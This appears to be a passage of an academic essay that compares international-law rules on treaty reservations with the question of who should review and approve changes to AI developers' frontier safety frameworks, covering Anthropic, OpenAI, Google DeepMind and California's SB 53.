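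The schools differ most over silence. Supporters of opposability hold that once B has been silent for twelve months, A's reservation is valid between A and B, and nobody ever has to decide whether it was compatible. Supporters of permissibility reply that B can accept only a reservation that A was entitled to make. If A's reservation was incompatible, B's silence did not make it valid, and a court could still find it incompatible many years later.

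The final Guide supports the permissibility view on this point. Under guideline 3.3.3, one state's acceptance of an impermissible reservation does not affect its impermissibility. A year earlier, the International Law Commission had drafted a guideline that made express acceptance of such a reservation "itself impermissible". The final text drops this and places no condition of permissibility on acceptance. A government therefore breaks no rule by accepting an incompatible reservation, but its acceptance cannot make the reservation valid.

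Acceptance by every party is different, because together the parties can change their treaty. Pellet once proposed that the depositary expressly consult all the parties and point out the legal problem. The reservation would stand if none of them objected. Silence would be stronger evidence of acceptance than it is under Article 20(5), because every government would have been told about the problem.

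Permissibility is the better reading of Article 19, mainly because opposability would leave Article 19(c) with no legal effect. But opposability fairly describes what happens when nobody has the power to rule on a reservation. If no court or committee ever considers State A's reservation, A will keep inspectors out of its factories even though the reservation was invalid from the start.

### General Comment 24

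Article 20 relies on other states to object, but they have little reason to do so when the treaty concerns human rights. A government that exempts itself from a rule on fair trials harms people in its own territory. Other governments are not directly harmed, and they may lose goodwill by objecting.

Because of this problem, the Human Rights Committee claimed the authority to decide whether reservations to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights are compatible with the Covenant's object and purpose. General Comment 24 (1994), on reservations, gives several reasons why the parties' objections are an inadequate test.

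First, the Committee wrote that human rights treaties such as the Covenant are not "a web of inter-State exchanges of mutual obligations", because they give rights to individuals. Reciprocity between states has no place in them, so states have often seen no legal interest in objecting. Second, only some states had objected, often without giving full reasons or clearly stating the legal consequences. The Committee therefore thought it unsafe to assume that a silent state found a reservation acceptable. It would treat objections only as "some guidance" on compatibility.

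The Committee then argued that compatibility must be established objectively, by reference to legal principles, and that this task was inappropriate for the parties to a human rights treaty. It also thought it could not avoid the task itself. If a prisoner complains about a trial and the state has a reservation to the article on fair trials, the Committee cannot decide the complaint without knowing whether the reservation is valid. The Committee still based its position on General Comment 24 in 2006, when Sir Nigel Rodley, one of its members, explained that position to a working group of treaty bodies (United Nations, 2006).

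Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, attacked the whole system in an opinion in the Blake case. He observed that the compatibility test applies only between the reserving state and the states that object, and that objecting states often have political motives. A party's silence does not show that it believes a reservation is compatible, and the Vienna Conventions don't settle who makes the final decision. He thought the worst flaw was that a reservation can stand if no state objects, even if it obstructs the bodies that supervise a human rights treaty. He saw the Blake case as an example, because a restriction on a state's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction had limited what the Court could do.

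Cançado Trindade traced the gap to 1951, when neither the majority nor the dissenters foresaw that human rights treaties would acquire their own supervisory bodies. He wanted future treaties to define those bodies' powers over reservations, and he expected existing bodies to assert their competence through their decisions in the meantime. His point about silence is hard to answer, since a government may stay silent for many reasons unrelated to the treaty. The obvious difficulty with his solution is that a body asserting its own competence is judging the extent of its own powers.

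### The replies of three governments

The United States, the United Kingdom and France all sent critical replies to General Comment 24. All three had their own reservations to the Covenant, so they were not neutral, but their arguments deserve attention.

The United States replied that the Covenant does not give the Committee the power to issue binding interpretations, and that the drafters could have included such a power but chose not to.

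France took the strictest position. It argued that the treaty created the Committee, which has only the powers the parties gave it. In France's view, the parties alone decide whether a reservation is incompatible, unless a treaty provides otherwise.

The United Kingdom conceded more, accepting that the Committee must be able to take a view on a reservation when its work requires one, but not that such a view could have the force of a court's ruling. It also questioned the idea that human rights treaties need their own rules. As Pellet and Müller note, the United Kingdom pointed out that the Court had devised its approach in 1951 precisely because of the special characteristics of the Genocide Convention. Since the object and purpose test came from a case about a human rights treaty, it is difficult to argue that it does not suit such treaties.

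This last point is right about the test but does not fully answer the Committee, which also used the object and purpose test. The Committee's complaint was about who should apply it. In 1951 the Court could not have given that role to an expert committee, because the Genocide Convention did not set one up.

Pellet and Müller take a middle position. They think the Committee was right that it could assess reservations but wrong about why. They trace this power to the Committee's functions rather than to anything unique to human rights, because no supervisory body can do its job without knowing which obligations a state has accepted. United Nations (2004), a working paper on reservations to human rights treaties, reaches a similar result from the principle that a judicial or quasi-judicial body can determine its own jurisdiction. The power to assess reservations does not make the Committee's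 assessments binding, however. Regional human rights courts can issue binding decisions, but the Committee can only make recommendations, on reservations as on any other subject.

They also challenge the Committee's argument about reciprocity. Like human rights treaties, treaties on the environment, disarmament and commodities contain duties owed to all the parties together. Some reciprocity also remains in human rights treaties, because a state that excludes a duty cannot demand that other parties perform it, even though they still owe it to everyone else. For instance, when European governments objected to the United States reservation on the death penalty, they did not free themselves from the Covenant's rules on life and cruel punishment. These are good reasons to keep one set of rules for all treaties, but they do not make state objections more reliable. If many other treaties lack reciprocity,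 governments have weak reasons to object under those treaties as well.

### The Commission's settlement

The Commission's Guideline 3.2 allows contracting states, dispute settlement bodies and treaty monitoring bodies to each assess a reservation within their own competence. Pellet (1996), writing as the Commission's rapporteur, had similarly concluded in *Second report on reservations to treaties* that the different mechanisms coexist. The version of the guideline that Pellet proposed in 2005 also mentioned domestic courts. According to an International Law Commission record, one member asked the Commission to keep that reference, but the final list omits it.

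The five guidelines that follow set out what each assessment is worth:

- Under guideline 3.2.1, a monitoring body may assess reservations in order to perform its functions. Its assessment has "no greater legal effect than that of the act which contains it".
- Under guideline 3.2.2, states that set up a monitoring body should specify, where appropriate, what it may decide about reservations and where its competence ends.
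- Guideline 3.2.3 requires a reserving state to "give consideration" to the body's assessment. It must take the assessment seriously but need not follow it.
- Guideline 3.2.4 preserves the competence of states and courts when a treaty also has a monitoring body.
- Under guideline 3.2.5, a court's assessment binds the parties to a dispute if the court can issue binding decisions and had to assess the reservation in order to decide the case.

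The 2010 draft of guideline 3.2.1 gave a monitoring body's conclusions the same legal effect as the rest of its monitoring work. The final version, from 2011, ties their legal effect to the document that contains them. If the Human Rights Committee calls a reservation incompatible while commenting on a state's report, that finding has the legal effect of a comment on a report. The same finding in a regional court's judgment binds the state concerned.

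This settlement meets the American objection because it gives the Committee no binding power that the Covenant did not already confer. It follows the British view that a body needs some answer to do its work, and it contradicts the French claim that only the parties may assess a reservation. It also goes against the Committee's position that the task is inappropriate for states, since the Guide leaves states fully entitled to carry it out.

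This arrangement does not prevent contradictory answers. Suppose the pesticide treaty has an expert committee and also lets parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. If C sues A and the Court finds A's reservation compatible, the ruling binds only A and C. The committee can still call the reservation incompatible when it next reviews A's report, and a state outside the case can agree with the committee. The guidelines provide no appeal from one assessor to another. In practice the other assessors would probably defer to the Court, but only out of respect for its reasoning and reputation.

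### The two-thirds rule

A treaty can avoid much of this by setting its own procedure. The best-known example is Article 20(2) of the 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (CERD), which bans reservations that are incompatible with the convention's object and purpose or would inhibit the work of the bodies it sets up. The same article treats a reservation as breaking this ban once two thirds or more of the parties have objected. Under Article 20(1), states have ninety days to object after the Secretary-General circulates the reservation.

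The convention has about 182 parties, so about 122 would have to object to a reservation to reach the two-thirds threshold. No reservation appears to have come close. The threshold was more realistic at the start, when the convention needed 27 parties to enter into force and 18 objections would have been enough. The rule has become harder to use as more states have joined, because a new party that doesn't object to other states' reservations still raises the number of objections required.

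The clause is less clear about what follows when fewer than two thirds of the parties object. It does not expressly make the reservation compatible, but the International Court of Justice read it that way in the 2006 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. Rwanda had also excluded the Court's jurisdiction under CERD. Because fewer than two thirds of the parties had objected, the Court concluded that it could not regard the reservation as incompatible. On that reading, no reservation can fail the test if more than a third of the parties do not object.

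The rule also discouraged the committee that supervises the convention from judging reservations. In 1978 the committee decided that it had to take reservations into account and had "no authority to do otherwise". It thought that even a unanimous decision that a reservation was unacceptable would have no legal effect. By 2003 it was more willing to comment. It told Saudi Arabia that a broad and imprecise reservation raised concern about compatibility, and encouraged the government to review it with a view to withdrawing it. In August 2006 the committee's members still disagreed about its powers. According to United Nations (2007), one wondered whether Article 20 left the committee any competence to assess validity, while another argued that nothing in the article prevented it from taking a position. According to the same record, the committee systematically invites states to reconsider their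 reservations, and states do not object to the exchange.

Other treaties set the threshold lower. Under a 1954 convention on customs facilities for tourists, a reservation made after the negotiations closed was allowed only if fewer than a third of the contracting states objected within 90 days. The 1961 convention on narcotic drugs and the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances also let a third of the parties block a reservation. With 182 parties, a third would be 61 states, which is half the number CERD requires but still far more than usually object to a reservation.

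### Comparing the arrangements

Leaving the decision to individual states respects consent and produces a working answer within about a year, without a court, a budget or a vote. It also lets a government act on its own reading of a treaty when others are indifferent. But the answers are inconsistent and depend on which foreign ministries have the staff and political will to read other countries' reservations. An objection may also achieve little, as State C found.

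A court gives reasons and a final answer, but it has to wait for a dispute, it needs jurisdiction, and its ruling binds only the states in the case. A state can sometimes use the reservation itself to remove that jurisdiction, as several did when they excluded Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Courts are therefore much better at settling particular disputes than at checking every reservation to a treaty.

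Monitoring bodies are better suited to routine checking. They see every party's reports and can apply one standard to all of them, including to reservations that no government has opposed. But they have limited authority, since a state may consider an adverse finding and still keep its reservation. They also have some interest in the outcome, because a finding against a reservation often widens the range of matters they can examine. Regional courts can issue binding rulings, which solves the problem of authority but makes that self-interest a more serious concern.

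A collective vote gives one answer for every party, which neither Article 20 nor the Commission's settlement can guarantee. But voters need not give reasons, so a reservation could fail because the reserving state is unpopular or survive because that state is powerful. The bigger problem in CERD is that inaction favours the reserving state, and most governments do not respond to most reservations. If the convention had required two thirds of the parties to approve each reservation, the same inaction would have defeated nearly all of them.

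## Choosing who would decide for a developer's framework

Under treaty law, other states, courts and monitoring bodies share the decision on a reservation. Outside parties have no such role in a developer's framework unless a law or the framework itself gives them one. Any proposal for a reviewer therefore has to start from the people who approve changes today, nearly all of whom work for the developer or sit on its board.

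### Who approves changes now

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the officer is in charge of implementing. The Board of Directors then approves the changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026) commits the company to publishing each new text on or before the day it takes effect and recording the differences in a change log. Outsiders may therefore first see a change on the day it takes effect.

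The same policy provides for a third party to check compliance about once a year, covering the policy's main procedures but not "substantive outcomes". In October 2024, Anthropic doubled its testing interval and also reported that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. A reviewer limited to procedure could have reported the delay, but the longer interval would have been outside the reviewer's remit, provided the company had adopted it properly.

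At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee has the final say. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the Board may reverse them.

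OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), still gives the advisory group and the committee a part in safety decisions about models, but it does not settle who will approve changes to the rewritten framework.

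OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Several senior officers may propose updates to it, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. Both receive them "for oversight", but the document gives neither an express veto.

Google DeepMind provides the least detail. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company checks at least once a year whether the framework is still appropriate and whether the company has followed it. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the updated version, but the framework does not name those bodies or give them an express power to reject it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the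 framework still relies on internal judgment.

The most important difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is the effect of board inaction. Anthropic cannot change its policy until its Board acts, whereas a decision by OpenAI's leadership on the Preparedness Framework stands unless the Board reverses it. OpenAI's rule has the same weakness as silent acceptance in treaty law, because both treat inaction as approval.

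Developers also have some freedom to decide whether a change needs the amendment procedure at all. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In 2024 the company replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing model autonomy, and it later acknowledged that the policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic believed the new test was stronger, and it may well have been, but a reviewer who saw only formal amendments would not have known about the substitution. Whoever is chosen as reviewer therefore needs notice of any interpretation that changes how a commitment works.

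### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can block

The Trust's role grew in 2026. Version 3.2 let it request outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, and required regular briefings. The Trust also receives the company's Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and its reasons for going ahead with them, along with the internal feedback on each report.

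The Trust has a real veto in one situation. Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little risk because other companies' models already pose similar dangers. If that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both the Board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

The Trust has a veto over Risk Reports but not over changes to the policy that grants it. In principle, the Board could listen to the Trust's objections and then delete the veto.

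Changing "in consultation with" to "with the approval of" in the policy would make the Trust a reviewer. The policy would also have to require the Trust's consent to any later change to that clause, or the Board could restore the old wording. Even then, the Trust's independence would depend on matters the policy's governance section does not cover, such as who appoints the trustees, who can remove them and who pays for their advisers.

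### What California law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 directly regulates changes to frameworks. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject or suspend the change.

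California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it.

These two sections enforce whatever text is in place but let the developer choose that text. A developer that weakens its pause commitment and publishes an honest reason on time can then train past the threshold without a penalty for breach, so the law gives it a reason to amend the commitment before it crosses the threshold.

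The law sets some limits on revisions. A revised framework must still describe the developer's approach to all ten listed topics, including thresholds, mitigations and how the developer updates the framework. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A dishonest justification could break this rule, although the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A revision that lowers the safeguards would still meet both requirements if it covered all ten topics and the developer gave a truthful commercial reason for it.

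The developer is also the first to judge whether a modification is "material". The Attorney General could dispute that judgment in court, but only after learning of a change that the developer thought too small to justify publicly.

### Which document the law reaches

A power to reject changes would be little use if it applied to the wrong document. Anthropic keeps separate compliance frameworks so that its Responsible Scaling Policy can stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. OpenAI has made a similar division. Its governance framework, published in May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

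Because the two documents are separate, a company could remove a pause commitment from its voluntary policy without changing its compliance document. The Attorney General and the courts would then have to decide whether California's duty to comply with a published framework extends to the voluntary policy. A legislature that wants to protect such commitments should define the reviewable framework by its content, so that it includes any published document in which the developer commits to limits on dangerous models.

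California's wording does not determine what New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 or the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows. Anyone relying on them would need to check whether each one expressly gives an authority the power to approve, suspend or reverse a change to a framework. A developer's duty to publish, notify others of or explain a change does not give an authority that power. A power to order particular safeguards would also matter, because an authority could use it to restore a protection without ruling on the framework's text.

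OpenAI's procedure for updating its governance framework offers some evidence about the European Code, since it does not require a European authority's approval before a change takes effect. The company commits to assessing the framework at least every twelve months. If it finds that it is not adhering to the Code, it will draw up a remediation plan and update the document as appropriate. However, this is one company's account of its own process, and it does not define what the authorities may do after a change.

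### Comparing the candidates

The table gives rough judgments about six possible reviewers. The last column describes each reviewer's current powers under the company documents and the California sections discussed above.

| Candidate | Independence | Access to evidence | Expertise | Speed | Present power over changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Low | Full | Mixed, with staff support | Days or weeks | Approves at Anthropic; may reverse at OpenAI |
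| Trust or foundation | Moderate, depending on appointments | Good, if the company briefs it | Needs advisers | Weeks | Consultation at Anthropic; oversight at OpenAI |
| Outside auditor | Moderate, depending on who chooses and pays | Set by contract | Strong on testing | About a month | None over substance |
| Other developers | Low | Published text only | Strong | Weeks, if they respond | None |
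| Regulator | High | Set by statute | Has to recruit | Weeks or months | No power to reject in the California sections |
| Court | High | Through evidence in a case | Relies on witnesses | Months or years | Can hear penalty cases from the Attorney General |

#### Boards, trusts and foundations

A board can see all the company's information and can act within days. But it would often be reviewing its own decision, or a decision by a chief executive whose plans it has already backed. Its members also have to consider the company's commercial position, which may be the reason for the revision.

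Board approval is still useful as a first stage. The directors could record how they understand the framework's purpose, which commitments the revision weakens, and why they think the revision is compatible with that purpose. A later reviewer could then examine their reasoning, and the directors would find it harder to approve a major weakening of the commitments as a routine edit.

A separate trust or foundation can give more weight to the public's interests because it does not run the business. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is partly separate in this way because it belongs to the Foundation's board, and the Preparedness Framework lets the Board reverse a decision. Anthropic's Trust must give approval in certain cases, but it only advises on amendments. The best arrangement would combine these features by requiring the company to get consent from a body outside management for any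 revision that reduces a commitment.

Such a body would need technical help. Trustees can see that an amendment changes a test from every six months to every nine, but they may not know whether a model could cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic's Trust can already request external review of a Risk Report, and it would make sense to extend that power to proposed amendments.

#### Outside auditors

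Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports would be a reasonable starting point for choosing who audits revisions. Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and know how those tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the work and those above them in the reporting line must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The company also wants reviewers with an incentive to be candid, so it would exclude a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

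The reviewers get a nearly complete copy of the report, which the company may redact only to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they can publicly disagree with its reasoning. At a minimum, the policy requires this review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review in other cases.

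This procedure applies only to Risk Reports, but Anthropic could extend it to changes to the policy. An auditor would be well placed to test a technical claim behind a change, such as that a new safeguard blocks as much misuse as the old one. Deciding how broadly to state a framework's purpose requires a different skill, and a panel that includes a lawyer or a former judge would do this better than a testing organisation alone.

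Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. An auditor's report is also not binding by itself. If the Board may adopt the revision despite a critical report, the auditor is only an adviser, and somebody else still has to decide.

#### Other developers

The option closest to the treaty system would let other developers object to a revision. METR lists twelve companies with published safety policies, so each would have eleven peers. These peers understand the technology, and some have written thresholds and safeguards of their own.

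Developers also have a stake in each other's revisions, because one company's weaker safeguards can give another a reason to weaken its own. States often lack such a stake when another government makes a reservation to a human rights treaty. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can consider the safeguards on other public models when it decides whether a release adds much risk.

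That stake gives competitors mixed motives. A developer might object to a harmless revision to slow a rival, or stay silent about a harmful one because it wants the same freedom. Some of the twelve companies also have financial ties to one another. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and NVIDIA sells chips to several of the others. Anthropic's rule against financial interests would disqualify some of its best-informed peers.

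A voting rule would not solve this. Under a two-thirds rule, like the one in the convention on racial discrimination, eight of the eleven peers would have to object to block a revision. Under a one-third rule, four would. Either way, companies would mostly be judging a published text without the test results behind it, and they would need advice on competition law before voting on a rival's safeguards. Peer objections are a poor basis for the decision itself, but they are worth collecting as evidence, particularly where a peer explains that it would weaken its own policy in response.

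#### Regulators and courts

A regulator could apply one standard to every developer and, if the law allowed it, demand unpublished evidence. California already has some of the necessary rules. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the redacted information for five years. A regulator reviewing framework revisions would need the right to see that information when it matters to the decision.

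Anthropic offers some support for an outside decision-maker. It thinks the best way to implement its recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It accepts that national regulation might do this. The proposal does not mention amendments to a company's policy, but an authority able to judge safety arguments would have most of the knowledge it needs to judge amendments.

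The main objection is that a regulator with a veto becomes a co-author of a document the company is supposed to write. Companies might respond by promising less. A legislature could reduce this effect by letting the regulator reject a revision only if it weakens a commitment in a way that is incompatible with the framework's purpose. The regulator would have to give reasons, and it could not insist on safeguards the company had never promised. This would still discourage some ambitious commitments, since a company would know they might be hard to withdraw.

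A court has the strongest claim to independence, but it has to wait for a case, which under the California penalty section means waiting for the Attorney General to bring one. The court would then interpret the framework to see whether the developer had broken it, and might have to decide which version applied on a particular day. Neither California section provides for a ruling that a properly published revision was invalid. Courts would be more useful for hearing appeals from a regulator's decisions, where they could check its reading of the framework without designing the safeguards themselves.

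If a legislature is willing to act, the best of these options is a regulator with a narrow power to reject changes, whose decisions can be appealed to a court. No other candidate is likely to combine independence, access to confidential evidence and authority over developers that would prefer not to take part. Without legislation, the most a company can do is require a trust's consent to changes and appoint an outside expert to advise the trust. This would be much better than consultation, though the company would still write the rules that bind it.

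### Five versions in 134 days

Anthropic's recent revisions show how fast a reviewer would have to work. The company put versions 3.0 to 3.4 into effect within 134 days. The table applies three possible review periods to each version, counted from the date it took effect: 30 days, 90 days (as under the convention on racial discrimination), and the twelve months the Vienna Convention normally allows for objections.

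| Version | Took effect in 2026 | Days since previous version | 30 days end | 90 days end | Twelve months end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | n/a | 26 March 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 24 February 2027 |
| 3.1 | 2 April | 37 | 2 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 2 April 2027 |
| 3.2 | 29 April | 27 | 29 May 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 29 April 2027 |
| 3.3 | 26 May | 27 | 25 June 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 26 May 2027 |
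| 3.4 | 8 July | 43 | 7 August 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 8 July 2027 |

On 8 July 2026, the twelve-month period would have been open for all five versions, a 90-day period for three, and a 30-day period for only the newest. Even with 30 days, versions 3.2 and 3.3 would each have arrived three days before the previous version's period ended.

Overlapping periods would cause problems because later versions build on earlier ones. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, and version 3.2 gave the Trust new powers over the review of those reports. If a reviewer upheld an objection to version 3.0 in January 2027, the decision would call into question the part of version 3.2 that strengthened oversight. The company would also have spent almost a year making decisions about models under the rejected text.

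Google DeepMind revises its framework less often, with about seven to nine months between the version dates on its *Frontier Safety* page. A twelve-month objection period would still be too long, because each new version would appear while the previous one was open to objection. A 90-day period would avoid this overlap.

The short gaps between versions also show a weakness in California's publication rule. A developer has 30 days to publish a material modification and its justification, but Anthropic twice replaced a version after 27 days. If a developer made material changes at that pace and used the full 30 days, the public could learn the reasons for a change only after another version had replaced it. Anthropic avoids this by promising to publish on or before the date a change takes effect. OpenAI's governance framework allows the same 30 days as the statute.

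States get twelve months to object to a treaty reservation, partly because many governments have to read each one and decide separately. An appointed reviewer needs less time. Anthropic considers 30 days enough for an outside expert to comment on a full Risk Report, which is more demanding to review than most framework revisions. Reviewing a complete rewrite, like version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, might reasonably take 90 days.

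### Review before or after a change takes effect

In the treaty system, states usually object after a reservation is public, and some object after the treaty has started to apply to the reserving state. Under California law, developers can also disclose a change after making it. Reviewing revisions afterwards lets the developer correct a faulty test at once, lets the reviewer look at what the developer did with its new freedom, and means nobody has to spend time on revisions that turn out not to matter.

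Some consequences of a revision cannot be undone. If a developer relaxes its security requirements and someone steals a model's weights, restoring the requirements does not recover the weights. The same is true if the developer releases the weights publicly. Even an ordinary product launch under the revised framework creates customers, contracts and revenue that a reviewer may hesitate to disturb. The developer can also cite months without an accident as evidence that the change was safe, although severe harms are rare enough that a few months without one are weak evidence.

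Advance review avoids these problems but could slow useful corrections, so it should apply only to revisions that weaken a commitment. A developer could still add duties or make clarifications immediately, but it would have to send the clarifications to the reviewer, who could reclassify any that changed a duty. A reviewer could probably have checked the two minor updates in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy in a few days.

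If a revision weakened a commitment, the old text would stay in force while the reviewer considered the new one. The reviewer would have 30 days, which could be extended once to 90 for a major rewrite. If Anthropic had submitted version 3.0 on the day it took effect, a 90-day review would have delayed it from late February to late May. That is a long delay in this industry, but Anthropic could have shortened it by sending the reviewer a draft while its Board was still discussing the text.

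A rule that delays only weaker commitments would rarely stop developers from responding quickly to new dangers, though they may object that it would. A company can almost always be more careful than its framework requires. In August 2026, while it was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made clear that the company could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it.

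A developer might still have an urgent reason to loosen a restriction. During a wave of cyberattacks, for example, it might want to give hospitals or power companies access to a model that its framework keeps internal. The reviewer could allow a temporary exception for named users, with a fixed end date and a full review before any renewal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already has a fast track for urgent safety reports, so a similar procedure for revisions would not be unusual.

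Some review afterwards would still be necessary. A reviewer may misjudge how a new threshold will work, and the combined effect of several small changes may only become clear later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already commit to reviewing their frameworks at least once a year, and Anthropic commissions its procedural check about as often. The reviewer could use these occasions to compare the current framework with the first version that passed review and to examine any interpretations the company adopted without an amendment.

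The rules must also cover what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that doesn't object to a reservation in time is treated as having accepted it. The same default here would reward a developer for overloading the reviewer with long revisions or withholding the evidence needed to assess them. For revisions that weaken a commitment, the old text should stay in force until the reviewer approves the new one. This gives a slow reviewer considerable power over the company, so the developer should be able to challenge a missed deadline in court or, where the scheme is voluntary, before an arbitrator both sides chose in advance.

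## What happens to an incompatible change

If a reviewer finds a revision incompatible with a framework's purpose, someone has to decide which text the developer must follow. The Vienna Convention leaves the equivalent question open for treaties, because it bars an incompatible reservation without specifying the consequences for the state that made it. Pellet (2010), in *Fifteenth report on reservations to treaties*, recounts that in 1968 the United States proposed excluding prohibited reservations from the ordinary rules on acceptance and objection. The conference adopted a text without that wording, and its records do not explain why.

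### Three possible answers

Suppose a state joins a treaty with a reservation that excludes Article 5, and a court later finds the reservation incompatible. Governments and lawyers have given three answers about the state's resulting legal position.

One view is that a state that makes an incompatible reservation is not a party to the treaty at all. The International Court of Justice said so in 1951, and France defended the same view in its reply to General Comment 24. On this view, a reservation is a condition of the state's consent, so an invalid reservation makes the consent invalid too. When Burundi attached a reservation on joining a 1973 convention on crimes against diplomats, Israel, Italy and the United Kingdom refused to treat its accession as valid until it withdrew the reservation. France and West Germany also objected to the reservation but did not reject the accession.

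Another answer is that the state is a party, but Article 5 does not apply to it. Belgium took this position in 1975 on several reservations to the convention on diplomatic relations, including some it had earlier called incompatible with the convention's "letter and spirit". The United Kingdom has also argued that severing a reservation should remove the provision it relates to. The problem is that the state gets exactly what it asked for. Pellet objects that an invalid reservation then has the same effect as a valid one.

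The remaining answer is severance, under which the reservation has no effect and the state is bound by the whole treaty, including Article 5. Several European governments now write this into their objections. Sweden, for example, declared that the convention on disability rights applied in full between itself and El Salvador, "without El Salvador benefiting from its reservation". Pellet doubts that an objection alone can have this effect, because one state cannot impose a treaty obligation on another. The main support for severance comes from human rights courts and committees.

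### Belilos and Loizidou

A police board in Lausanne fined Marlène Belilos for taking part in an unauthorised demonstration. She complained that the board was not the independent tribunal that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. Switzerland relied on a declaration it had made when it joined the Convention, which said the guarantee required only ultimate control by the courts.

In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights treated Switzerland's declaration as a reservation and found it invalid under the Convention's own conditions for reservations rather than the object and purpose test. Under guideline 3.3.1 in the Centre for International Law text, the consequences are the same for both kinds of invalid reservation. The Court then held that Switzerland was bound by the Convention "irrespective of the validity of the declaration". Switzerland's consent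 was easy to establish, because Switzerland regarded itself as bound and had told the Court so.

In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, complained that Turkish forces were keeping her from her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted individual complaints in 1987 and the Court's jurisdiction in 1990, but with territorial restrictions that would have excluded her case. The case was harder because Turkey argued that if the restrictions were invalid, its acceptances were void as well.

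The Court found the restrictions invalid and kept the acceptances. Pellet quotes its reasoning at length:

- The Convention protects individuals across Europe, and severance would extend that protection to everyone within Turkey's jurisdiction.
- Turkey must have known that its restrictions were of doubtful validity. Other states had consistently accepted the system without conditions, and several protested after Turkey's first declaration. Turkey then filed the second one anyway, which showed "a willingness on her part to run the risk" of losing the restrictions.
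- What Turkey's representatives said later, including in court, could not undo its original intention to accept the system.
- The restrictions could be separated from the rest of the text, leaving a complete acceptance behind.

The argument about risk is the least convincing. A state may keep a condition despite other states' protests because the condition matters a great deal to it. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge at the International Court of Justice, proposed a stricter test in a 1959 dissent. If a state would have been wholly unwilling to accept an obligation without its reservation, a court cannot ignore the reservation and still hold the state to the obligation. Under that test, Turkey's statements should have counted for more.

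The Court had a better reason to discount what Turkey said during the case. Any state that has just lost an argument about its reservation has an incentive to call the reservation essential. A developer defending a revision would have the same incentive.

### Rawle Kennedy and Trinidad's exit

The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 24 went further than the European Court. It called severance the "normal consequence" of an unacceptable reservation and did not make this depend on the state's intent. France and the United Kingdom objected that a state cannot owe a treaty obligation it has refused. The Committee applied its approach in the case of Rawle Kennedy, a prisoner in Trinidad and Tobago.

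The Atlas of Torture's *Communication No. 845/1999* (1999) reports that a court convicted Kennedy in 1988, but he won a retrial on appeal. The retrial in 1993 ended in another conviction and a death sentence, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal refused him permission to appeal again.

On 26 May 1998 Trinidad left the Optional Protocol on individual complaints and rejoined it the same day with its reservation about prisoners sentenced to death. The government had explained that international complaints took so long that it could not carry out death sentences within the time its highest court allowed. Kennedy filed his complaint in December 1998.

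In November 1999 the Committee found the reservation incompatible with the protocol because it discriminated against condemned prisoners. It then said it was "not precluded from considering" Kennedy's complaint. Pellet notes that the Committee said nothing more about the consequences, and he thinks Trinidad's continued membership of the protocol "cannot be taken for granted".

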